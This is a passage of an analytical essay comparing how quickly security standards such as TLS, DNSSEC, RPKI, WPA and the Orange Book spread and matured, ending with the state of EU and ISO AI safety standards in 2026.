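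The first baseline requirements allowed certificates to last 60 months, with a planned cut to 39 months. By 2025 the limit was 398 days. That April, the forum's members voted to reduce it to 47 days in stages (DigiCert lists the dates). Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted were in favour.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
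|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Authorities will also have to check more often that an applicant controls the website. They could previously reuse each result for 398 days, but will eventually have to repeat the check after 10 days.

The first two cuts change little for most popular sites. In Helme's June 2026 crawl, 77% of certificates were already valid for 90 days, and about 15% were valid for more than 200. The last cut will affect nearly all of them, since only 0.3% were valid for 47 days or less.

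Under a 47-day limit, a false certificate issued on 10 July 2011 in the DigiNotar attack would have expired on 26 August, two days before the Gmail user's post. The attacker could still have read people's email for most of August.

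## What made later changes spread faster?

In early 2012, three and a half years after the IETF published TLS 1.2, monitors on North American research networks recorded almost no connections using it. TLS 1.3 accounted for nearly a fifth of connections on those networks after 15 months. Post-quantum key exchange, which protects recorded traffic from future quantum computers, reached 44% of popular websites within two years of NIST standardising the algorithm behind it.

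Five things may explain why later changes spread faster: new default settings at a few large companies, automation, visible warnings to users, public shocks, and deadlines with penalties. They overlapped in time, and the same companies were often behind several of them, so it is hard to attribute any rise to just one. The evidence is strongest for default settings.

### Defaults at a few large companies

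*Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* (Holz, Hiller and colleagues, 2020) followed the protocol from its drafts to late 2019. The study combined scans of about 275 million domains with the same passive monitoring that Kotzias and colleagues used, which by then covered more than 400 billion connections. It also included 11.8 million connections from phone apps other than browsers, recorded by a privacy app that more than 22,000 Android users had installed. The April 2019 figure below comes from an earlier version of the study, *The Era of TLS 1.3* (Holz, Amann and colleagues, 2019).

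| Share using or supporting TLS 1.3 | Earlier | Late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections on North American research networks | 4.6% (April 2019) | 19.5% (November) |
| Connections from Android apps | 0.01% (January 2018) | 16% (October) |
| Popular domains | About 21% (May 2019) | 31% (November) |
| Country domains, such as .de and .fr | 7.5% (May 2019) | 11.3% (November) |
| .com, .net and .org domains | 5.8% (May 2019) | 9.3% (November) |

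A handful of companies accounted for most of the spread of TLS 1.3. Cloudflare's servers handle encryption for other people's websites. In May 2019 it served 13.5% of the popular domains that supported any version of TLS, but 59.8% of those that supported TLS 1.3. It had turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 for customers on its Free and Pro plans in September 2016, almost two years before the final standard was published. But Cloudflare received under 7% of TLS 1.3 connections, while Google received half and Facebook 27%.

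The sudden jumps at individual hosting companies come close to proving that defaults caused the rise, which a large market share alone doesn't do. Thousands of website owners are unlikely to have decided separately to upgrade in the same few weeks. Holz and colleagues found that no websites hosted by Squarespace supported TLS 1.3 before February 2019, but nearly 90% did by March. At another host, SingleHop, the share rose from about 15% to nearly 85% in four months. Among Swedish domains, the share rose from 4.5% to 38.6% between May and August 2019, and a single regional company, one.com, hosted 86% of the Swedish domains with TLS 1.3.

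GoDaddy is a rough comparison group. It hosted 15% of the .com, .net and .org domains that used TLS, and almost none of them had TLS 1.3 in November 2019. Its customers could read the same news as other site owners, and their visitors used the same browsers, but GoDaddy had not adopted TLS 1.3. Support was also only about 4% at Amazon and under 2% at Microsoft's Azure.

The comparison between countries is weaker evidence. Across 54 country domains, TLS 1.3 was somewhat more common where Cloudflare had more customers (a rank correlation of 0.30). Leaving out six outliers raises the correlation to 0.56. Four of those outliers were Denmark, Sweden, Slovakia and Ukraine, where regional hosts rather than Cloudflare had made the switch to TLS 1.3.

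Besides defaults, timely software support helped TLS 1.3 spread. OpenSSL supported it one month after the standard was published, compared with three years and seven months for TLS 1.2. TLS 1.3 also made connections faster, which gave large companies a commercial reason to adopt it. Facebook could test it with little risk because it controlled both the apps and the servers. It reported that more than half of its traffic already used TLS 1.3 when the standard came out.

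Holz and colleagues end by urging network engineers and researchers to think harder about how this concentration affects internet technology. In their 2019 version, they note that companies such as Amazon control only the server end of a connection, so they cannot test new protocols as safely as Google or Facebook, and they ask whether customers will drift towards companies that can test more safely. TLS 1.3 also encrypts most of the handshake, so outside researchers learn less by watching traffic. The large providers are now best placed to know how a new protocol performs, and they may stop sharing this knowledge if it conflicts with their business.

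### Free, automatic certificates

A website needs a certificate before it can use TLS with ordinary browsers. In 2015, the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 for a basic one-year certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). Installing it often took an administrator more than an hour, and a 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured.

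Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. A program on a website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, usually to place a particular value at a particular address on the site. Once Let's Encrypt finds the value there, it issues the certificate, which the program installs and later renews. No employee takes part, which keeps costs low enough for the certificates to be free. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates.

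Over the same period, encrypted page loads grew from 39% to more than 80% of the worldwide total, according to ISRG (2019), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues, who built the service, credit it with significant growth in encryption, but their own data suggest its direct effect on traffic was small. Its certificates protected only 3.6% of full handshakes by users of Firefox's test version. There were 94,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019 and ended up with a Let's Encrypt certificate, and 75% of them had previously used another authority's certificate. Busy websites account for most page loads, and they could already afford certificates.

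The case is better for small websites. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), a study of a million sites by Google and the University of California, San Diego, found that encryption correlated with cost and the choice of hosting provider, but not clearly with a site's age or server software. Let's Encrypt made certificates free, and automation let hosts encrypt every customer's site without the customer doing anything. About 200 hosting providers had built Let's Encrypt into their services by 2019. One of them, Unified Layer, accounted for 27% of all publicly reachable domain names with a Let's Encrypt certificate.

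Automation also helped sites stay encrypted. Although Let's Encrypt certificates last only 90 days, just 2.2% of the popular sites using them had let one expire, compared with 3.9% of all encrypted sites.

### Chrome's "not secure" label

Google used its Chrome browser to press the remaining unencrypted websites to adopt encryption. In 2016 it announced that Chrome would eventually label all of them "not secure". It began with pages that collected passwords or card numbers, then added any page where a user typed something, and in July 2018 extended the label to every unencrypted page. *HTTPS or bust* (2018) reports that 56.62% of desktop requests to Cloudflare's servers came from Chrome, so more than half of desktop visitors would see the label.

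Most of the increase in encryption between the announcement and the full label came before the label, so the label cannot have caused it. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018) reports that over the whole period, the encrypted share of Chrome traffic on Android rose from 42% to 76%, and the number of the web's top 100 sites that encrypted by default rose from 37 to 83. By February 2018, five months before the full label, these figures were already over 68% and 81 (Google, 2018).

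Google's announcement that it would label unencrypted sites, and the partial labels that came first, may have sped up the adoption of HTTPS because site owners knew what was coming. Let's Encrypt, which Google sponsored and which was growing quickly in the same two years, may also have sped it up. Google applied the label everywhere at once, so there is no group of unlabelled sites for comparison.

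The label also did not bring encryption to every page. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page loads in Chrome that were encrypted reached 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off. Many of the remaining unencrypted addresses immediately redirect to an encrypted page, so users never had time to see the label. Switching was not especially hard for many of the organisations responsible, but it "simply has not received attention". Other unencrypted pages belong to home routers and office networks, whose private addresses have no single owner for a certificate authority to verify, and a warning cannot change that.

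Since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users by default for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection to a public site, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026). Ten years after the first announcement, so few of these connections remained that the median user in an earlier trial saw fewer than one warning a week. In 2016, when more than half of Chrome traffic on Android was unencrypted, people would have seen the prompt far more often and would probably have learned to click through it.

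### Forward secrecy after Snowden

At least one first-hand account supports the link between Edward Snowden's disclosures and the shift to forward secrecy. The other evidence for the link is timing. The developer of the tool How's My SSL? worked at Twitter in 2013, when the disclosures described the US National Security Agency collecting web traffic to decrypt later. The developer and a colleague wanted to know which of Twitter's users had software that supported forward secrecy, so they built the tool to find out and used the results to make decisions.

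Other factors also contributed to the rise. Operators were already changing their settings because of Lucky Thirteen and the attacks on RC4, which Holz and colleagues credit with speeding up the move to TLS 1.2. In 2014, Heartbleed, which most operators repaired within a month, showed that attackers could steal a server's private key. The elliptic-curve form of forward secrecy can also be faster than RSA key exchange. The disclosures probably account for some of the rise, but nobody has measured how much.

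Five years later the move to forward secrecy was still incomplete. Alashwali, Szalachowski and Martin (2019), in *Towards Forward Secure Internet Traffic*, tested servers in autumn 2018 with the options that Chrome offered before TLS 1.3. Among those that responded, 5.4% of popular domains and 26.2% of randomly chosen internet addresses selected a method without forward secrecy. Of the popular domains that did so, 39% supported forward secrecy and selected it when the researchers' program offered nothing else. Their operators needed only to change a setting. The news had evidently prompted operators who were paying attention to switch, and TLS 1.3 dealt with the rest by making forward secrecy compulsory.

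### The card industry's deadline

The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the major card brands, sets security rules for businesses that handle card payments. In April 2015 it gave them until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on SSL and TLS 1.0. A business that missed the deadline risked failing the security scans the rules require.

That December, the PCI Security Standards Council (2015) moved the deadline to 30 June 2018, which extended the notice from 14 months to 38. Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, said the migration was technically simple but raised many business issues, and that the council did not want to protect merchants "at the expense of turning away business". In its *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015), the council thanks associations of retailers, restaurants and hotel technology companies for their feedback.

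The council kept the original June 2016 deadline for payment processors to offer TLS 1.1 or later. But until 2018, a business that failed a scan because of an old version could get an exception by showing a written plan to migrate. Payment terminals could keep the old versions after 2018 if someone verified that the terminals were not vulnerable to known attacks.

The deadline's effect is unclear. Three months before the new date, most encrypted websites in the survey DigiCert cited still accepted TLS 1.0. Many of those sites never handle a card, so the figure does not measure compliance, but it provides little evidence that businesses had moved early. When Holz and colleagues sorted popular sites by type in 2019, government sites had by far the lowest support for TLS 1.3, and financial sites were also well below average. They suggest that such organisations act when a rule requires it. If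 so, a distant deadline may also give them a reason to wait.

The card council's change was harder to make than the others because a shop that turns off TLS 1.0 may lose sales, while the other changes mostly added an option. The council also relied on scans and paperwork for enforcement and could grant exceptions to businesses that complained, whereas Chrome can automatically reject a certificate without log receipts.

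### Post-quantum key exchange

NIST invited cryptographers to submit quantum-resistant algorithms in December 2016 and published the ML-KEM standard in August 2024. When Helme crawled the most popular websites on 13 June 2026, 819,002 responded, and 358,115 of them (44%) agreed to use a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method. The crawler recorded a key exchange for only about 646,500 sites, and 55% of those used the hybrid. By that measure, the hybrid had passed the test for majority use 22 months after NIST published its standard, and two months before the IETF published its own standard for using such hybrids in TLS.

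Helme attributes this to Cloudflare and Google, which turned the hybrid on by default for the very large number of sites they serve. The published counts are not broken down by company, so this is an inference. It is convincing because few owners of ordinary websites would have looked for post-quantum encryption themselves, and the change required nothing from them.

The default was also easy to change because if a visitor's browser does not support the hybrid, the browser and server use an older method and the page still loads. The hybrid works only with TLS 1.3, but most of the sites already used that version, so the slow work of getting it past middleboxes was already done.

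Counting from publication makes post-quantum key exchange the fastest change in the history of TLS. Counting from the start of the work does not.

| Change | Preparation | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 | 5 years from publication to support in Chrome | Majority of connections about 1 year later |
| TLS 1.3 | 4 years 4 months from first draft to publication | Majority of popular sites less than 4 years later |
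| Post-quantum key exchange | 7 years 8 months from NIST's call to its standard | Majority of popular sites with a recorded key exchange 1 year 10 months later |

By June 2026, nine and a half years had passed since NIST's call. TLS 1.3 reached a majority of popular sites a little over eight years after its first draft. Most of the time saved was in deployment, after a few companies had something they were willing to turn on for everyone. Choosing and testing the algorithm still took most of a decade.

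The 44% also overstates how much traffic has this protection, because it counts sites that will use it with an up-to-date client. Helme had to upgrade the crawler's software before it could detect the hybrid. Browsers support the hybrid, but How's My SSL? reports that some other programs do not.

Certificates are further behind. Every site in the crawl with a recorded key type still proved its identity with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a quantum computer could forge. Replacing these signatures is less urgent, because an attacker would need the quantum computer at the time of the connection and could not use it on old recordings. Google and Cloudflare aim to complete their move to post-quantum cryptography, including signatures, by 2029, about 13 years after NIST's call.

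## Do other security standards show the same pace?

TLS is a biased sample because people study its history only after nearly everyone ended up using it. Looking only at successful standards can show a forecaster how long success takes, but not how often standards succeed. Four other efforts have dates we can compare with those of TLS: Wi-Fi encryption, signed domain names, checks on internet routing, and government evaluation of computer products.

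### Wi-Fi encryption

Wi-Fi encryption protects the link between a device and an access point, such as a home router. The 1997 Wi-Fi standard included a method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), and four years later researchers disclosed a severe flaw in its design. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, replaced WEP with a stopgap called WPA in 2003 and then with WPA2 in 2004, according to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Security*.

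WPA2 then remained the newest version for 14 years. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef published KRACK, an attack on WPA2's handshake, and the alliance announced WPA3 the following January. Tom's Hardware's *Poorly Designed WPA3 Wi-Fi Standard Leads to Multiple 'Dragonblood' Flaws* reports that WPA3 let devices fall back to WPA2 so older equipment could still connect, which made downgrade attacks possible.

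In April 2019, Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen published those attacks and others that leaked information about passwords. According to bit-tech (2019), they blamed the alliance for designing WPA3 in private, so that outside experts could not criticise it before release. TLS 1.3, which was openly reviewed, came out in the same year as WPA3, and its ordinary handshake has had no comparable break. WPA3 was harder to secure in one respect, because on home networks it relies on a password that somebody chose.

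Since 1 July 2020 the alliance has required WPA3 in every newly certified device, but few networks seem to use it. *In Numeris Veritas* (2025), a study of industrial Wi-Fi networks, found WPA3 on 1.9% of them, WPA2 on 73.9% and WEP on 6.3%. For *Wardriving assessment across Mexico*, researchers at the security company Kaspersky drove around three host cities of the 2026 football World Cup and recorded 84,588 Wi-Fi signals. In Mexico City, 81.2% used WPA2 and 83.5% used either WPA2 or WPA3, so a little over 2% used WPA3. More than 95% of the signals were in the 2.4 GHz band, which suits older equipment, so the survey may have missed some newer networks.

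Slow replacement of hardware explains much of this. A browser update can bring TLS 1.3 to an old laptop, but many households get new Wi-Fi encryption only when they buy a router. Computer Weekly reports that two older generations, Wi-Fi 4 and Wi-Fi 5, still made up 73% of Speedtest samples in early 2026. CableLabs (2026), the cable industry's research laboratory, describes a "chicken-and-egg problem" with a new WPA3 compatibility mode. Access points will use it only once phones and laptops support it, and device makers have little reason to add support until access points do.

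WEP declined at about the same pace as old versions of TLS. In 2016, Kaspersky analyzed 31 million hotspots and found WEP on 2.7% of them, 13 years after WEP's replacement came out (ISPreview, 2016). TLS 1.0 took almost 12 years to fall to a similar share of connections.

### DNSSEC

The Domain Name System translates a name such as a shop's web address into the numerical address of a server. It originally had no way to prove that an answer was genuine. DNSSEC, which the IETF published in its current form in 2005, adds digital signatures to the answers.

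Two groups have to act before anyone benefits from DNSSEC. The owner of a domain must sign its records and get the registry (the organisation that runs, say, .com or .nl) to publish a fingerprint of the signing key. The operator of the resolver, the server that looks up names for users, must check the signatures. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, puts checking at 36% and properly linked signed domains at 7% in 2025, and calls adoption "still low after 20 years".

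Popular sites do only somewhat better. *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) gives a figure of 18% for the 1,000 most popular domains. *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026), a vendor's analysis of Cloudflare data, found that 9.9% of queries went to signed domains but only 0.57% were protected end to end.

Domain owners have had good reasons to hesitate over adopting DNSSEC. Setup takes several manual steps, often with different companies, and a mistake can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. APNIC compares this to getting website certificates before the process was automated.

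Some national registries have overcome the problem. By early 2023 about 60% of Dutch .nl domains had DNSSEC, partly because of financial incentives, and the Czech, Norwegian and Swedish registries had passed 50%, according to CircleID (2023). In .com, about 7 million domains had signatures, roughly 4% of the 159 million that now exist.

Several national registries have also automated the link between a domain and its registry. The registry for .com needs approval to do the same from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. In July 2026 the IETF published Sheng and Thomassen's *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*, which is intended to help with that approval. According to APNIC, the guidance is that registries should refuse any update that would break a domain, and that resolvers should keep a new setting for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so that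 an owner can quickly undo a mistake.

### Routing security

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. For most of the internet's history, networks accepted these announcements without verifying them, so an error or an attack at one network could divert traffic meant for another. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the statement, a check called route-origin validation. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) dates the RPKI specification to 2012.

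Signing took 12 years to reach a majority. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported that on 1 May 2024, signed statements covered more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older and more common type of internet address. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports a record of 67.4% of all announced routes on 29 June 2026.

Far fewer networks reject bad announcements. In February 2026, only 26.6% of APNIC's internet measurement points had this protection, according to its *Routing security in APAC* (2026). The share was 61.3% in the region that includes the United States and Canada, and 13.2% in Asia-Pacific. Operators sign early because signing carries little risk, and put off filtering because they fear dropping legitimate traffic.

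These figures may understate the benefit, because some of the largest networks filter invalid routes. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet. But signing can also go wrong, and Kentik describes how a faulty statement for North Korea's four blocks of addresses cut off the whole country.

The maturity of RPKI is disputed. In September 2024 the White House called it a mature and readily available technology. *Are We Actually There?* (Shulman, Vogel and Waidner, 2026) tests that description. An earlier version of the study, *RPKI: Not Perfect But Good Enough* (2024), found vulnerable software and inconsistent specifications, and reported that networks ran RPKI in a "fail-open" mode, which lets traffic through when the checks fail. The researchers still favour deployment, and in APNIC's *RPKI: Deployed is better than perfect*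 (2024) they call it very academic to demand full maturity first, because no real system ever reaches it.

RPKI's original checks also cover only the network where a route starts, so a route with a false path can still pass. At the beginning of 2026, about 0.5% of networks had published the records needed for a newer check on paths, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

### The Orange Book and Common Criteria

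Government evaluation is the closest of the four to AI safety testing, since outside experts examine a complicated product and decide whether it is good enough. It is also the least encouraging. Lipner, who reviewed the original criteria and worked on the technology behind them, recounts its history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

In the late 1960s, computers that served several users at once became common, and US defence agencies needed to keep classified files from users without clearance. A task force under Willis Ware reported in 1970 that existing technology could not do this safely. In August 1983, after 13 years of research and several cancelled projects, the Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It ranked products from class D, for minimal protection, to class A1, which required a formally verified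 design.

The department expected manufacturers to start at C2, a fairly undemanding class, and work their way up, but few did. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeats for new versions of the same product. More than a third came in 1994 and 1995, after a government policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" had required C2 for systems that handled national security information.

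Manufacturers and evaluators often disagreed about what the criteria meant. A draft had named IBM's RACF as a candidate for C2, but evaluators placed it in C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files were free of data from deleted ones. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for the lower classes, and manufacturers hired people to write them, mainly to satisfy the evaluators rather than to help their own programmers. An online forum about how to interpret the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries.

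The larger problem was a lack of buyers. The higher classes required strict separation of information by classification level, which commercial customers didn't want. A Navy experiment found that an email system built this way was almost unusable. *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier, 2001) adds that testing was expensive and only a few laboratories could do it.

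The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999, and 17 countries were evaluating products under it by 2015. But by then independent researchers had shown that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. In 2014 the US branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features. Lipner credits the Orange Book with making manufacturers more aware of security, but thinks it did more harm than good because it drew so much research into dead ends.

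### Baker's lessons for AI

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, reviewed the same history in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a June 2025 case study for Microsoft. He says that after sixty years, setting standards and testing against them is still the closest thing to an answer, but "at best a partial success". He attributes much of the failure to politics and policy, and expects us to learn a lot from this history about how AI safety and security standards will succeed and fail.

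Microsoft's introduction to the series reports that experts from eight fields agreed early decisions are hard to undo, and cites Baker's view that these decisions carry the "DNA" of their historical moment. The Orange Book is a good example. It was designed to protect classified files on shared mainframes, and it kept that focus while personal computers and networks changed what customers needed. An AI standard written around today's chatbots could become outdated in the same way.

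Binding rules can take even longer to write than voluntary standards. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops about standards in five other fields, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, helped to organise. Speakers said that a new US workplace-safety rule goes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years; TLS 1.3 took a little over four. The workplace rules aren't meant to be novel and depend heavily on work by other standards bodies, so the full time from idea to rule may be even longer.

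The CSET report says AI standards have been slow to emerge because AI has no agreed definition and because a standard tied to one kind of system may soon be out of date. A speaker on cybersecurity recommended updating standards in small steps as threats change, which would be difficult if each rule took a decade.

### Why some standards spread and others stalled

The table applies the milestones used for TLS to the other cases. A dash means a milestone does not apply or has no clear date.

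| Standard | Published | Did the design hold up? | Majority use | Older version or practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | Yes, so far | In under 4 years | TLS 1.2 still permitted |
| WPA2 | 2004 | Design flaw published after 13 years | Yes, date unclear | WEP on 2.7% of hotspots in 2016 |
| WPA3 | 2018 | Flaws published after about a year | Not after 8 years | WPA2 still dominant |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | – | Not after 21 years | Most domains still unsigned |
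| RPKI | 2012 | Disputed | Signing after 12 years; filtering not after 14 | About a third of routes still unsigned |
| Orange Book | 1983 | No | Lower classes only | – |
| Common Criteria | 1999 | No, for broad evaluations | – | Replaced the Orange Book in 1999 |

Standards seem to spread fastest when those who take on the work and risk of adopting them also benefit. RPKI is a useful test because this is truer of signing than of filtering. An operator that signs protects its own addresses with little effort or risk. An operator that filters risks losing its customers' traffic, while much of the benefit goes to the owners of other addresses. Signing is well past half, and filtering is at about a quarter. The two percentages count different things, but the gap is too large for that to be the only reason.

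The pace also depends on whether early adopters gain or lose by moving first. A website that turned on post-quantum key exchange early lost nothing, because older browsers could still connect. The first owners to sign their domains risked outages even though few resolvers checked the signatures. The first manufacturers to build highly secure systems for the Orange Book paid for years of development and then found hardly any customers. Digital Equipment cancelled its system in 1990 for that reason.

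A few organisations that control the defaults can overcome both problems. Between April and July 2026, China's national internet registry raised the share of the country's routes with signed statements from 4% to 81%, according to Kentik. One of its signed files grew from 69 combinations of address block and network to almost 20,000. The change would probably have taken years if it had required thousands of separate decisions. APNIC observes that filtering can also spread quickly within a country once a few large carriers turn it on.

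Control over new products is less powerful. The Wi-Fi Alliance could require WPA3 in devices it certified, but it couldn't replace the routers already in people's homes. The US government could decide what its agencies bought, but it was too small a customer to change what manufacturers built for everyone else.

### The cases that never matured

The Orange Book never reached maturity, and the Common Criteria's broad evaluations of operating systems ended in the United States without reaching it. DNSSEC has not reached majority use. RPKI is about halfway there, with widespread signing but limited filtering. Wi-Fi encryption is harder to classify, because WPA2 became nearly universal but its design proved flawed, and WPA3 has not yet replaced it.

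Leaving out the unfinished cases makes fields look quicker to mature than they are. Suppose a field counts as mature once most people use a version whose design has withstood attack. TLS met that test by June 2022, about 27 years after SSL 2.0. Four other fields have not met it: Wi-Fi encryption after 29 years, government evaluation after 43, DNSSEC after 21 and RPKI after 14. Even if DNSSEC and RPKI met it tomorrow, the median time to maturity for the five would be about 27 years.

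The five cases were chosen because their histories are well documented, so they can't show what share of standards fail. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes another failure, in which NIST tried to set federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s and then reversed course. Choi traces NIST's current preference for voluntary frameworks without concrete targets to that experience.

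## How far have AI safety standards and the means of checking them come?

By December 2026, standards bodies, governments and AI developers had published several AI safety standards, and most leading Western developers followed at least one. On the milestones used for TLS, AI has reached publication in some areas but not others. It is still far from having standards that withstand analysis, because there is little evidence yet on whether companies that follow the published standards build safer systems.

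AI safety standards are hard to check partly because most of them govern management. They may require a company to name a person responsible for risk, for example, or to keep records of tests. Outsiders can check compliance with such requirements only if the company gives them access to its staff and files, whereas they can measure compliance with the IETF's ban on SSL 3.0 themselves. Other AI standards set a measurable level of safety, such as the highest rate at which a model may give dangerous answers in a specified test.

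*Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) argues for using international standards bodies to make military and other safety-critical AI more trustworthy. It says measurable standards are scarce partly because testers need a precise rule, and goals such as "fairness" or compliance with international law have no common mathematical definition.

### The EU's missed deadlines

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places duties on developers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The Act describes the duties in general terms. The developer of an exam-scoring program, for instance, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Commission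 cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on how the law is being introduced.

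The first deadline of 23 months was very optimistic, because European standards take six years on average, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports. The drafters also started before the law was settled. According to the European Commission's revised request, the original request covered the technical areas of the proposed Act, whose final text appeared 14 months later. Researchers who analysed TLS 1.3 had a similar problem with its changing drafts.

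In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average to four years. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready.

By then, the delay had already led the European Union to postpone the high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. For systems used in areas such as hiring and education, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

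The regulation gives late standards as one reason for the postponement. Another is that national governments were slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures the Act requires. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. The extra time has some value, because without it developers would have faced legal duties with no agreed way to show they met them. But it helps only if CEN and CENELEC finish the standards before the new dates.

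The postponement also gives developers more time to release systems that will be exempt from the rules. If a developer lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This gives developers a reason not to redesign old products, and exempt systems could stay in use for years, as old versions of TLS did.

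### What the first harmonised standard requires

CEN and CENELEC approved their first standard for the EU AI Act in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It took effect as a harmonised standard through a Commission decision on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026), three years and five months after the original request. TLS 1.3 took four years and four months from first draft to publication, so this isn't unusually long for one document, but the standard is only one part of a larger set.

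The standard, EN 18286, sets out how organisations that provide AI systems in any industry should define, implement and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). An auditor can use it to check whether the company behind the exam-scoring program has a procedure for testing accuracy and follows it, but the standard sets no limit on how many exams the program may score wrongly.

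The other standards were still in development in October 2026. They are meant to cover the Act's technical requirements, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and some may be easier to measure. Work had sped up considerably by February, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), which follows the drafting. By then the Commission had reviewed a technical report explaining how the standards fit together.

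The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards that would let makers of machinery, medical devices and other products comply with the AI Act and the laws on their products at the same time. These will build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which don't exist yet.

### The Ombudswoman's request for openness

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their standards can have legal effects across the EU. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was not doing enough to make the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. One of its concerns was that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial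 intelligence*.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission in her decision of 25 November 2026. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission keeps the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and is working to involve more civil society groups. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions.

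The history of TLS suggests that openness matters for both safety and democratic accountability. Outsiders found flaws in the public drafts of TLS 1.3 before its release, but didn't find flaws in WPA3, which was designed privately, until after its release. Working drafts of the European AI standards circulate mainly among committee members until the public comment stage, so fewer people can spot a weak requirement early. Openness would also make it easier to see which companies are shaping the rules and whether they gain from delay.

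### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It specifies a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, including policies, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and regular internal reviews. An accredited auditor can certify a company against it. Anthropic, for example, announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate is evidence of how a company organises its work, but the standard sets no minimum level of safety for the company's models.

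CEN's *prEN 18286*, a description of the draft European standard, lists an annex that matches the draft's requirements to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has therefore probably done some of the work for EN 18286. But the EU has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, so the certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

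Wallin and Reddie note that the ISO committee responsible for AI also writes procedures for assessing the performance of machine-learning systems. Such procedures could let two laboratories test a system in the same way and compare results, though someone would still have to decide what result is good enough.

In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Both are voluntary. The framework groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to choose its own measurements and targets. This fits the preference for voluntary frameworks that Choi describes.

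### The code of practice and developers' own frameworks

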